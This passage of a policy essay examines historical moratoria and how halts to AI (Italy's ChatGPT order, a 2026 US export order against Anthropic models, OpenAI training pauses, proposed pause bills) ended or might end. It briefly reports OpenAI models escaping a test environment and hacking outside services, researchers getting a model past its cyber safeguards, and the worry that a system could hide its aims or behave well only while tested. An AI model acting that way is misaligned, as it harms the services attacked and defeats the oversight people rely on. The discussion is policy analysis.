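| US gain-of-function funding, 2014 | None, but a goal of under a year | A new policy | Ended after 38 months |
| US gain-of-function funding, 2025 | "At least until" a policy due in 120 days | The new policy, then guidance and a review board as well | Indefinite funding ban for some research, and the rest still paused in late November |
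| All nuclear tests, 1958 | One year, renewable | The date, unless talks made progress | Collapsed after 34 months |
| US nuclear tests, 1992 | Nine months | The date, with a later ban unless another country tested | Still in force after 34 years |
| German reactors, 2011 | Three months | The date | Permanent closure |
| Swiss GM crops, 2005 | Five years | The date | Still in force after 21 years and five extensions |
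| Commercial whaling, 1982 | None, but a review by 1990 | A three-quarters vote for new limits | Still in force 40 years after it began |

The recombinant DNA halt fits Barnett's quick category well. The 2014 halt lasted more than three years, so it fits only if that counts as quick. Germany's fits his category of indefinite bans, as does part of the 2025 gain-of-function halt. The American test halt, the Swiss moratorium and the whaling moratorium have lasted as long as many bans, but a government, a parliament and a large enough majority, respectively, could still end them. The 1958 moratorium fits neither category.

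Whether a moratorium was set to end on a date or on a condition didn't determine what became of it. Four of the moratoria had an end date, but the date's arrival was never enough on its own to make people resume the activity.

### Why some halts ended and others lasted

Rules helped end a halt when the people in charge wanted it to end. The Asilomar precautions and the 2017 framework each gave officials a replacement for the halt. But whalers had a scientific method for setting catch limits by 1994, Switzerland already had a law for approving GM crops one at a time, and American biologists were a day away from a new policy when Trump set it aside. Opponents of an activity can nearly always find fault with the rules for it, so having rules ready does little to end a halt if those opponents judge whether the rules are good enough.

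Demand for the activity mattered more to whether a moratorium lasted. Molecular biologists badly wanted to use recombinant DNA, and the Soviet leadership was determined to test new weapons in 1961. Few people in Switzerland were as eager for GM maize. The main exception is Germany's nuclear phase-out, which went ahead even though electricity companies stood to lose billions of euros. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four of them about €2.4 billion in compensation, which probably made the phase-out easier to keep.

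A halt is also easier to keep if there is a substitute for what it stops. Germany could get electricity from coal, gas, wind and the sun. Swiss farms could feed their animals without growing GM crops. Cheaper products had replaced whale oil for most uses long before 1982. From the 1990s, American weapons laboratories used supercomputers and small experiments to check that old warheads still worked, which made up for much of what they lost by not testing. Recombinant DNA had no comparable substitute. In gain-of-function research, where the halt ended and later returned, the two sides dispute whether scientists could learn as much from safer methods.

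Competition ended only one of these halts, and only when it came from the main rival. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests continued through four French tests in the Sahara but ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The later US moratorium has continued despite tests by China, France, India, Pakistan and North Korea, because more than a thousand earlier tests had left the United States with little to gain from more. The Soviet Union began using genetic engineering in a secret biological weapons programme in the 1970s, but Western scientists knew too little about it for it to affect their own halt. Switzerland has a moratorium on growing GM crops, and foreign farmers who grow them do not threaten the country.

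An AI pause would resemble the halts that ended more than the Swiss moratorium in three respects: companies and armed forces want more capable systems, there is no obvious substitute for them, and the United States and China each watch what the other builds. A pause might therefore be more likely to collapse than to last forever. That inference is weaker if a frightening accident led to the pause, as Fukushima did in Germany.

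### How much force the lasting halts needed

Most of the lasting halts needed little coercion. The American halt on nuclear testing needs none at home, because the government is restraining itself. Germany had only 17 reactors to close, all licensed and at known sites. In Switzerland, a field of genetically modified maize would be hard to hide, and officials already regulated seeds.

The 1963 test ban left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to verify a ban on them. Aircraft and ground stations could detect radioactive debris from tests in the atmosphere, so banning those tests required no inspectors. But a small underground test could be mistaken for an earthquake. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three.

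The whaling commission can't punish anyone, but member governments sometimes applied pressure themselves. In the 1980s the United States threatened Japan's access to fish in American waters, and Japan agreed to drop its formal objection to the moratorium. Japan then hunted whales under scientific permits, so the pressure did more to change the hunt's legal basis than to stop it.

Restrictions on human cloning and embryo editing, which Barnett also lists, rely more on criminal law. In Britain, placing a cloned human embryo in a woman is punishable by up to ten years in prison. In 2019, a Chinese court sentenced the scientist He Jiankui to three years in prison for his part in creating the first gene-edited babies. Enforcement has not required mass surveillance, because few people have the skills and a birth is hard to conceal for long.

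The gain-of-function ban has the most elaborate rules of the halts in the table. Under the U.S. Government's 2026 policy, scientists must state in writing whether a proposed project could be dangerous, and their institutions must certify the answer. The review board may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. Violators can lose federal research money for up to five years. Institutions that take federal money must also report risky work they fund in other ways, and a government working group is to consider rules for privately funded laboratories. Much of this is necessary because no one can see an altered virus from outside the laboratory, and someone has to judge what an experiment might produce before anyone does it.

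The lasting halts therefore took little effort to police mainly where outsiders could easily see the activity. They show that a long ban doesn't always need a powerful enforcer, but leave open whether a ban on something easy to hide would need one.

### How far to trust these cases

Eight halts are too few to estimate how often a moratorium becomes indefinite. Five of them are still at least partly in force or became permanent. Even if these eight were a random sample of all moratoria, that result would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

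These cases are not a random sample, and well-known halts probably over-represent the lasting ones, as well-known emergencies do. The cases are also not independent, since two involve nuclear tests and two involve the same kind of virus research. Barnett's list of quick moratoria includes the US drug regulator's 2013 action on genetic screening, which was mainly an order to one company, 23andMe, to stop selling a health test the regulator had not cleared.

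Choosing other cases would have led to a different conclusion. The European Union stopped approving new GM crops in 1998, when several governments refused to continue without rules for labelling and tracing them. It adopted those rules in 2003, while the United States was challenging the halt at the World Trade Organization, and approvals resumed in May 2004. Someone who looked only at the EU would conclude that halts to GM crops end once the rules are ready. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US government imposed a six-month halt on deepwater drilling, then issued new safety rules and lifted the halt about seven weeks early. Germany's reactor halt also followed an accident, had a short fixed term and affected a rich industry, but it ended in the opposite way.

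*Efficacy of AI Activism* lists more technologies that governments or researchers restricted or gave up, including nuclear weapons in Sweden and Kazakhstan, ozone-damaging CFCs, and two experiments in cooling the planet. Most of these halts were never meant to be temporary, so adding them would raise the count of lasting bans without showing whether promises to end a halt are kept. A fair test would start from every halt that began with a stated end, including local and forgotten ones, but nobody has compiled such a list.

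## How have halts to AI ended, and how would the proposed pauses end?

Governments and companies have halted particular AI models, training runs and data centres, but no government has imposed a general pause. The halts to models and training runs mostly ended within weeks, while those to data centres have lasted longer.

### Italy and ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. The authority called its order temporary but gave no end date.

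In April the authority gave OpenAI a list of requirements, most due by the end of the month. The company had to explain publicly how it used personal data, let people object to that use, and ask users to confirm their age. It did enough of this for ChatGPT to return to Italy on 28 April, after four weeks. The authority's investigation continued until late 2024.

The same authority issued a similar order in January 2025 against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. The companies behind DeepSeek had answered its questions by saying that they did not operate in Italy and were not subject to European law. If a halt ends only when a company completes a list of tasks, the company must be willing to do them.

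### The American order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

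At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This export restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not check its users' nationalities at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone worldwide, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

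The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the requirement would apply "until further notice" and threatened civil and criminal penalties. His letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story.

Lutnick did not need a declared emergency. He used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company of a new licence requirement. He cited two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, a regulation, allows a licence requirement when a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including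 China and Russia.

Neither provision clearly covered what Lutnick did. The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but he applied it to every foreigner. It was also unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model, since the user receives answers but not the model itself. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under the law, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

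The department's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by collecting huge numbers of its answers. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that, under the department's own rules, potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The order ended a week later, before any court could settle the question.

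Issuing the order also required little procedure. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

For most of the period from 1994 to 2018, presidents kept American export rules in force by declaring national emergencies, because Congress had let the underlying statute expire. The 2018 Act gave the rules a permanent basis, so no president or Congress has to renew the power that Lutnick used.

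### How the order ended, and what stayed

The halt ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5. The list included more than a hundred organisations, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

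By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Government testers agreed that the new safeguards were very strong, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, which suggests that the halt had prevented little harm. The company had an interest in saying so, but in an open letter more than eighty cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated. The new filter gave Lutnick a reason to lift the order without admitting it had been a mistake.

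He lifted it after Anthropic agreed to three conditions: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also said it would give the government early access to its most capable models and significant computing power for testing and research.

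Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that his letter set no criteria for doing so and gave no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal. Ten days before the June order, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Spencer Fane argues that the threat of another sudden order makes that scheme coercive in practice.

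In late June, OpenAI also limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not quite the process the company thought best.

The order also shows how hard it can be to tell whether officials are using a security power for another purpose. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. That doesn't show that the June order was retaliation, but when officials give no reasons for an order, outsiders have little evidence for judging whether it was.

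### OpenAI's training pauses

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most capable models from doing research tasks in which they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. Its staff then decided task by task which ones could safely resume.

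OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the pause was over but the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended before starting that run. It gave no start date and did not say how much evidence would be enough.

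One of the new models, Astra, was also behind schedule. On 7 August, OpenAI had concluded that Astra might be able to carry out extremely serious cyberattacks, and slowed its development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this may have been the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks later, on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The release alone doesn't show whether the larger run had gone ahead.

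A second training pause came that month, after experimental models used a flaw in the internet's address system to reach outside services. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had tightened security and barred internet access during training of its most advanced models.

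OpenAI decided for itself when to start each pause and whether it was safe to resume, much as the molecular biologists had done in 1975. Only the company knew whether it had met its own conditions. The pauses did lead to changes that took resources. Monitoring, for example, used about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models used to produce their output.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

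In the first version of its safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development of a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the model reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The company dropped this promise on 24 February 2026.

The main reason Anthropic gave was competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. It kept some commitments that apply only if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

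In a separate post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) said that the danger levels were also hard to judge. Its models knew enough biology to pass most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

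During a general pause, no new model would come out before the study was finished, but the result could still be ambiguous. If a company can't tell whether its own model has crossed a danger threshold, a regulator may also have trouble deciding whether a pause can safely end.

Other companies have made similar promises. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders quotes Meta as saying in 2025 that it would "stop development", and OpenAI as saying it would "halt further development", if a system became too dangerous to operate safely. A company can rewrite such a promise, as Anthropic did. OpenAI's pauses show that a company will sometimes stop, at least for a few weeks, to deal with a recent accident.

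### Local halts to data centres

Cities and national governments have halted the building of data centres several times, usually because of worries about electricity, land or water.

| Place | Halt | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer | One year, from July 2019 | New rules on where companies could build and how much power they could use |
| Singapore | From 2019, with no stated end | Approvals resumed in 2022 for a few efficient projects |
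| Dublin area | From about 2021, expected to last until 2028 | Regulators replaced it in December 2025 with a requirement that new centres supply their own backup power |
| The Netherlands, largest data centres only | Nine months, from February 2022 | A lasting ban, except at two sites |
| DeKalb County, Georgia | A few months, from 2025 | The county extended it into 2026 while it wrote zoning rules |

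Only the Dutch national halt became something close to a permanent ban. In Amsterdam, Singapore and Dublin, building resumed under tighter limits. Dublin's halt ended earlier than most people expected because regulators found a condition that builders could pay to meet.

A local halt is fairly easy to keep because companies can build elsewhere. It is also fairly easy to lift because engineers can measure whether a grid has enough spare power. Nobody has a comparable way to measure whether an advanced AI system is safe.

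### What short halts can tell us about a general pause

The halts to ChatGPT in Italy and to Anthropic's models in June 2026 ended quickly because each concerned one company's product and a fault that the company could fix, through steps such as training a filter or publishing a privacy notice. A general pause would respond to a danger that nobody yet knows how to remove, so officials would have no short list of fixes to check before ending it.

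A company whose product is the only one halted also has a strong reason to satisfy the regulator, because its customers can switch to a competitor. During the June order, Anthropic's customers could still use models from OpenAI and Google. In a general pause, no American company would lose customers to another American company's newer model. Each would have less reason to satisfy the regulator quickly, though together they could lobby much harder than Anthropic could alone.

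None of these halts lasted long enough for an agency to form around it or for the public to get used to it, so they can't be used to test most explanations for why emergency powers last. They do count against the simplest version of the ratchet, in which officials never give up a power to stop something, because Lutnick's order had no end date and he withdrew it after 18 days.

The new duties lasted longer than the halts. OpenAI kept the privacy notices that Italy had demanded, Anthropic kept its commitments to the US government, and OpenAI's researchers kept the new limits on internet access. Some of these duties are sensible after an accident. The power to reimpose the June order is harder to defend, because it covers any change in circumstances and Lutnick never said what would count as one.

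### When would the proposed pauses end?

The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* of March 2023 asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for "at least 6 months". It asked them to use the time to write shared safety rules, but did not make ending the pause conditional on finishing them. If the laboratories did not stop quickly, it said governments should impose a moratorium, but did not say how long that should last. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response, so nobody found out what would have happened after six months.

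A much shorter statement in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, did not want the ban lifted until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such systems safely and keep them under control, and "strong public buy-in". The statement did not define "broad" or "strong", or name anyone to judge whether the conditions had been met. It also did not call for the ban to end once they were.

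Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the pause on advanced AI would last until the new federal agency was "up and running" and had set rules and a process for reviewing models, according to the summary by Sanders and Casar. The summary mentions no end date. The pause would continue if Congress did not fund the agency, if the Senate did not confirm anyone to lead it, or if its staff wrote the rules late. Officials were more than ten months late with the 2025 policy on gain-of-function research, even though the agencies to write it already existed.

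If the new agency did finish its rules, the pause would end, but the ban on superintelligence would remain. The agency would also keep its power to monitor advanced systems at every stage and to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Anyone who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by people at the campaign group ControlAI, proposed preventing superintelligence for twenty years. This period is a target for how long the world should hold off, not an expiry date in a law. The plan would use the time to build national licensing systems and an international oversight body, which would still be needed afterwards to supervise powerful AI.

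The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit that GPT-4 probably exceeded in 2023, and would require governments to track AI chips. The halt would last until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risk. Since the United States and China would lead the agreement, neither could easily declare this condition met without the other.

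The slowdown that Dario Amodei and Altman called for in September 2026 has no rule for how it would end, and neither does the ban on superintelligence that British lawmakers have sought.

| Proposal | Date or condition | Who decides | If nobody acts | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | A minimum of six months | The laboratories, or governments if they stepped in | Laboratories could resume after six months; unclear for a government moratorium | Shared safety rules and outside audits |
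| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Scientific consensus and public support | Nobody named | The ban continues | Not stated |
| S. 4214, 2026 | New laws, one of which expressly ends the moratorium | Congress and the president | The moratorium continues | Reports, inspections and export controls |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | A working agency with rules in place | The new agency | The pause continues | The agency, its penalties and a permanent ban |
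| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Twenty years, as a target | Governments | Depends on the laws they pass | Licensing and international oversight |
| MIRI's draft agreement, 2025 | When development is safe enough | The member countries | The halt continues | Probably chip tracking, for as long as members saw a danger |

Of these proposals, only the 2023 letter gave a period in months, and only it would clearly have let work resume if nobody did anything. The later proposals aim at a larger danger, and their supporters could reasonably say that a date would be arbitrary. Without a date, though, someone would have to decide to let work start again.

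### How S. 4214 would work

The ending rule is easiest to follow in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214, 2026) because its text is short and specific. Sanders introduced the bill on 25 March 2026, and the Senate sent it to a committee. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, including work already under way. It defines these as sites that develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either very high-powered server racks or liquid cooling, whatever the site is for. Companies could keep training models in their existing data centres.

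To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that did all of the following:

- required the government to approve AI products before release, to ensure that they were safe and effective
- prevented AI from displacing workers, and shared the wealth of AI companies with the public
- ensured that new data centres did not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies
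- let local communities accept or reject each project, and ensured that it created union jobs

At least one of these laws would also have to state expressly that the moratorium was over.

If the bill became law and Congress then did nothing, the moratorium would continue. It would also continue if Congress passed a law on product approval but could not agree on how to share the wealth of AI companies. Even if Congress met every requirement over several years, builders would still have to wait if it left out the sentence ending the moratorium.

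One Congress cannot bind the next, so a later Congress could ignore the conditions and repeal the moratorium with a one-sentence Act. The main obstacle to ending the moratorium is therefore that the House, the Senate and the president would have to agree on a new law, whether or not it met the conditions.

If 45 senators wanted to keep the moratorium and 55 wanted to end it, a repeal bill would fall short of the 60 votes that most Senate bills need, and the moratorium would stay. If the original law had a two-year sunset clause, the moratorium would lapse, because the same 45 senators would be 15 votes short of renewing it. Provided that the House and the president did not block a renewal, the presence or absence of a sunset clause would decide the outcome whenever 41 to 59 senators supported the moratorium. A moratorium without a sunset clause would be even more likely to last because a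 House majority or a president who favoured it could usually stop a repeal too.

The sponsors may well want this. A member of Congress who cares mostly about building data centres would have a reason to vote for product approval and worker protection, which she might otherwise oppose. If the moratorium had a sunset clause, she could wait for it to expire instead. The pressure could produce such a bargain or just a long moratorium, depending on how badly companies needed new data centres and how far apart the parties were.

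Parts of the bill would remain in force after the moratorium ended. The energy secretary would have to publish a report every three months covering each AI data centre's finances, energy and water use, noise, wages and much else. To check these reports, the secretary could issue subpoenas, carry out inspections and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill gives no end date for the reports or these powers.

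The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those it would require Congress to pass. The ban would begin on the day the bill became law, before the United States had such laws itself, and like the moratorium it has no end date. If a later Congress repealed only the moratorium, companies could build data centres in the United States again while the export ban stayed in force. Other countries could then become exempt from the ban only by passing laws that Congress had decided not to pass.

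## Would a temporary AI pause be extended?

If officials had to certify that AI was safe before they could lift a pause, the pause would probably run past its planned end. A pause of several decades is much less likely, because companies, armed forces and rival countries would all have strong reasons to end it or break it. The chance of an extension depends most on whether all the leading AI countries had joined.

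### Barnett's case for an indefinite pause

In 2023 Matthew Barnett put the chance of an indefinite halt to AI at between 10% and 50%. He defined such a halt as legal restrictions, not necessarily permanent, that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed, predictable end date. By advanced AI he meant systems that could do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour.

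Barnett's estimate of 10% to 50% covers three routes to an indefinite halt, and only one starts with a temporary pause. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could adopt a short pause and then extend it, as he thought Germany had done with its nuclear reactors. Or they could regulate so strictly that nobody could build the technology, even if the law allowed it. His example was nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has hardly grown since 1990 although companies may still build plants. He did not divide the estimate among the three routes, so it doesn't show how often a temporary pause would become indefinite. When a critic challenged him, he said that a short pause could plausibly become indefinite, not that it was very likely to.

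Barnett expected extensions partly because nobody can strictly prove that an AI system is safe. Many researchers worry that a system could hide its aims even under close examination, so good behaviour in tests would prove little. Barnett doubted that any company could supply such a proof within decades, let alone six months, unless researchers became far better at understanding what goes on inside a model.

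How much this matters depends on what evidence of safety officials require. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models a safety test that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. If the risk stayed the same from test to test, a system with an 80% risk would pass five tests in a row about once in 3,000 attempts. A system with a 20% risk would pass all five 33% of the time, and one with a 10% risk 59% of the time. Such tests would soon expose a terrible system but would barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. A regulator could therefore lift a pause if they only had to rule out terrible systems, but never if they needed proof of safety. Even this assumes that a dangerous system can't recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

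In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) criticises some supporters of a pause for wanting a formal proof or an extremely broad consensus before it ends. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, and he favours being ready to slow AI down. He argues that waiting has its own dangers, such as war and engineered pandemics, so officials should compare the risk of going ahead with the risk of another year's delay.

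Barnett also thought that lifting the pause would frighten people. If chips and research methods kept improving while large training runs were illegal, companies could make a sudden jump in AI capabilities as soon as the law let them resume. This build-up is called a compute overhang. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, each existing chip could do the training work of eight after a two-year pause, and of 64 after a four-year pause. Carlsmith expects research to slow during a pause because researchers would have less computing power for experiments, so these figures are probably too high.

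Barnett argued that people could see the jump coming and might extend the pause to avoid it, which would make the eventual jump bigger. Few emergency powers become more dangerous to end the longer they last. Ending petrol rationing after six years, for example, was no more dangerous than ending it after three. Governments could reduce the danger by raising the legal limit on training in small steps, and Barnett accepted that they might lift a pause slowly.

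His last reason was that groups with other aims could take over the pause. Workers might want to keep it to protect their jobs, and other people might prefer the world as it is. The Senate bill to halt data centres already ties the end of the halt to worker protection and electricity bills. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, describe a proposed slowdown under which only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. If even a slowdown could eliminate that many jobs, most voters might want a full pause to continue whether or not AI had become safe.

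The moratorium on commercial whaling and Switzerland's moratorium on genetically modified crops also gained supporters who wanted to keep them whether or not the original reasons still applied.

### Why officials might keep putting it off

Bostrom compares lifting a pause to getting into cold water. A swimmer who has resolved to go in keeps deciding to wait a little longer. People often give far more weight to immediate downsides than to distant ones, so officials could sincerely plan to lift a pause next year and still prefer, each year, to wait.

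A pause could be extended indefinitely even if everyone who extended it was consistent. A healthy 40-year-old could reasonably prefer to wait twenty years for safer AI, but an 80-year-old could not. Bostrom points out that if the people in charge were always healthy and middle-aged, each generation of them would have its own good reason to delay.

Fear of blame would also make an extension more likely. Of the mechanisms that keep emergency powers in place, it fits an AI pause best, because the danger could return at any time and nobody could identify the patients who died for lack of a cure that AI might have found.

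Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but the amount of competition depends on the kind of pause. If a leading company paused voluntarily to spend its lead on safety work, the pause would end when a competitor caught up. A government moratorium could last longer, especially if a mass movement against AI had brought it about and made the idea of superintelligence disreputable. An international ban would be the most likely to become permanent, because it would be effective by stopping development everywhere, which would also remove the main pressure to end it.

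### Would anyone be ready to restart?

A pause could expire on time without AI development recovering. During the pause, researchers would take other jobs and chip makers would find other customers. Investors would learn that a government was willing to shut the industry down, and they would have to allow for another shutdown.

Suppose investors need five years to recover the cost of a new training centre and see a 20% chance each year that the government will impose another pause. They would see only a 33% chance of five uninterrupted years, so they would demand a much higher return or invest elsewhere. *AI pause*, which argues for pausing as soon as possible, also predicts, with approval, that a pause now would greatly increase the chance of another one later.

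A loss of investment would also shrink the companies with the most to gain from ending the pause, leaving them less money for lobbying. Ten years into the pause, the people who had once built large models might be a small group with little influence.

There are good reasons to doubt that the damage would last so long. *Financial costs of an AI pause* considers a two-year international halt, and a reader points out in reply that money leaving one industry moves to the next-best one. That money could return after the pause. AI companies could also keep selling their existing models, and the income could help them keep their staff and data centres. According to a podcast summary by Reed, one AI safety researcher expects little harm to economic growth because society could spend years learning to use existing models better.

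The investment argument also conflicts with the fear of a compute overhang. If investors left, companies would buy fewer chips, and the jump in AI capabilities at the end of the pause would be smaller. If companies kept buying chips, the jump would be larger, but restarting would be easy. The two fears can't both be fully right, though both could be partly right, since research methods might improve even as chip orders fell.

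### Who would press for an end

Most emergency powers that have lasted gave the state something it wanted, such as revenue or the authority to detain suspects. An AI pause would instead deny the state a technology that its military, intelligence agencies and finance ministry all want. Governments have occasionally kept such restrictions on themselves. The United States still refrains from nuclear tests, for example, but it had little left to learn from them.

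Exempting the armed forces from the pause would make a long extension more likely, because it would remove most of this pressure and officials might come to like being the only people with advanced AI. Bostrom lists a national security exemption among the ways a pause could backfire, because it would move AI work into the military and reduce democratic oversight.

Companies would lobby hard to end the pause at first, but their interests could diverge. The company with the best model when the pause began would not face a better one until the pause ended, so it might be content to keep selling that model. A company that was behind would badly want to resume development. Most halts to a technology have benefited few companies in the industry, but an AI pause could benefit some of the richest companies in the world.

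Patients have the most at stake. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. Patients can also be a powerful lobby. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists pushed American regulators into giving patients earlier access to experimental drugs. But those activists were asking for particular drugs, while patients during an AI pause would be asking for cures that nobody had invented yet and that might not exist even if the pause ended.

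The public might not press hard for an end to the pause either. Unlike a lockdown or petrol rationing, a pause would take away nothing people already had. They would keep their existing chatbots, and if these went on improving working life for years, as Reed's account suggests, few voters would notice what they were missing.

Whether a pause ends could depend as much on its legal form as on lobbying. *We're not ready* considers a pause that a president imposes by executive order and that the other party is likely to overturn when it next takes office. A pause set by a statute with no end date would be much harder to end.

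### Would rivals break the pause?

Barnett himself gave one of the best reasons to think a pause would not last. Any country that broke it could become enormously rich, and governments have not even eliminated tax havens, which offer a much smaller reward. He concluded that only a very strong global regime could keep a pause going for more than a few decades. One of his critics concluded instead that governments would feel pressure to lift a pause once AI capabilities had spread to the countries with the weakest rules.

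Carlsmith's figures suggest that this pressure could come within a few years. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, a group with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. Chips are fairly easy to find and count, since few companies can make the best ones and large data centres need a great deal of power. Research into better methods is much harder to detect. Carlsmith therefore thinks that a large group of countries could probably make a pause work for a few years, but that one lasting decades might fail because research is so hard to police.

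Rivals might not cheat on a pause. Carlsmith gives an example of a race between two countries, in which the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other one does, and 10% if neither rushes. If you expect the other country to rush, you do better by rushing too. But if you expect it to hold back, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth that. Each country would then have a reason to keep the pause for as long as it trusted the other to do the same.

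A pause of this kind would be stable while the trust lasted but could collapse within weeks once that trust failed, as the nuclear test moratorium did in 1961. It would also fail if one government did not believe in the danger and so saw no reason to hold back. One of Barnett's critics suggested that dictators might be unusually willing to keep a pause, because they are intent on keeping power and would not want to lose it to a machine.

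An international pause would be difficult to end in an orderly way, even if every member wanted to end it. Before a country could resume, it would have to show the others that its next system was safe, and the evidence might include its most valuable research secrets. Inside one country, companies can show such evidence to a neutral regulator. But Carlsmith doubts that the United States would trust an international body that employed Chinese staff, or that China would trust one that employed Americans. Members could agree to stop without sharing secrets, so stopping would be easier than restarting. A long pause or a sudden collapse would therefore seem more likely than an orderly end.

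### "Pause to do what?"

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause in AI development and quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of AI agents that had attacked the company Hugging Face. According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), Patel replied that a pause at that point would increase the risk of an AI takeover, and that anyone proposing one should be able to answer "Pause to do what?"

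Patel said he would support a pause before AI systems set off an intelligence explosion, in which each generation quickly builds a better one. They may soon be able to do AI research well enough to start this process. He would use the pause to make sure that the systems about to start it were well monitored, shared human aims and could pass those aims on to their successors.

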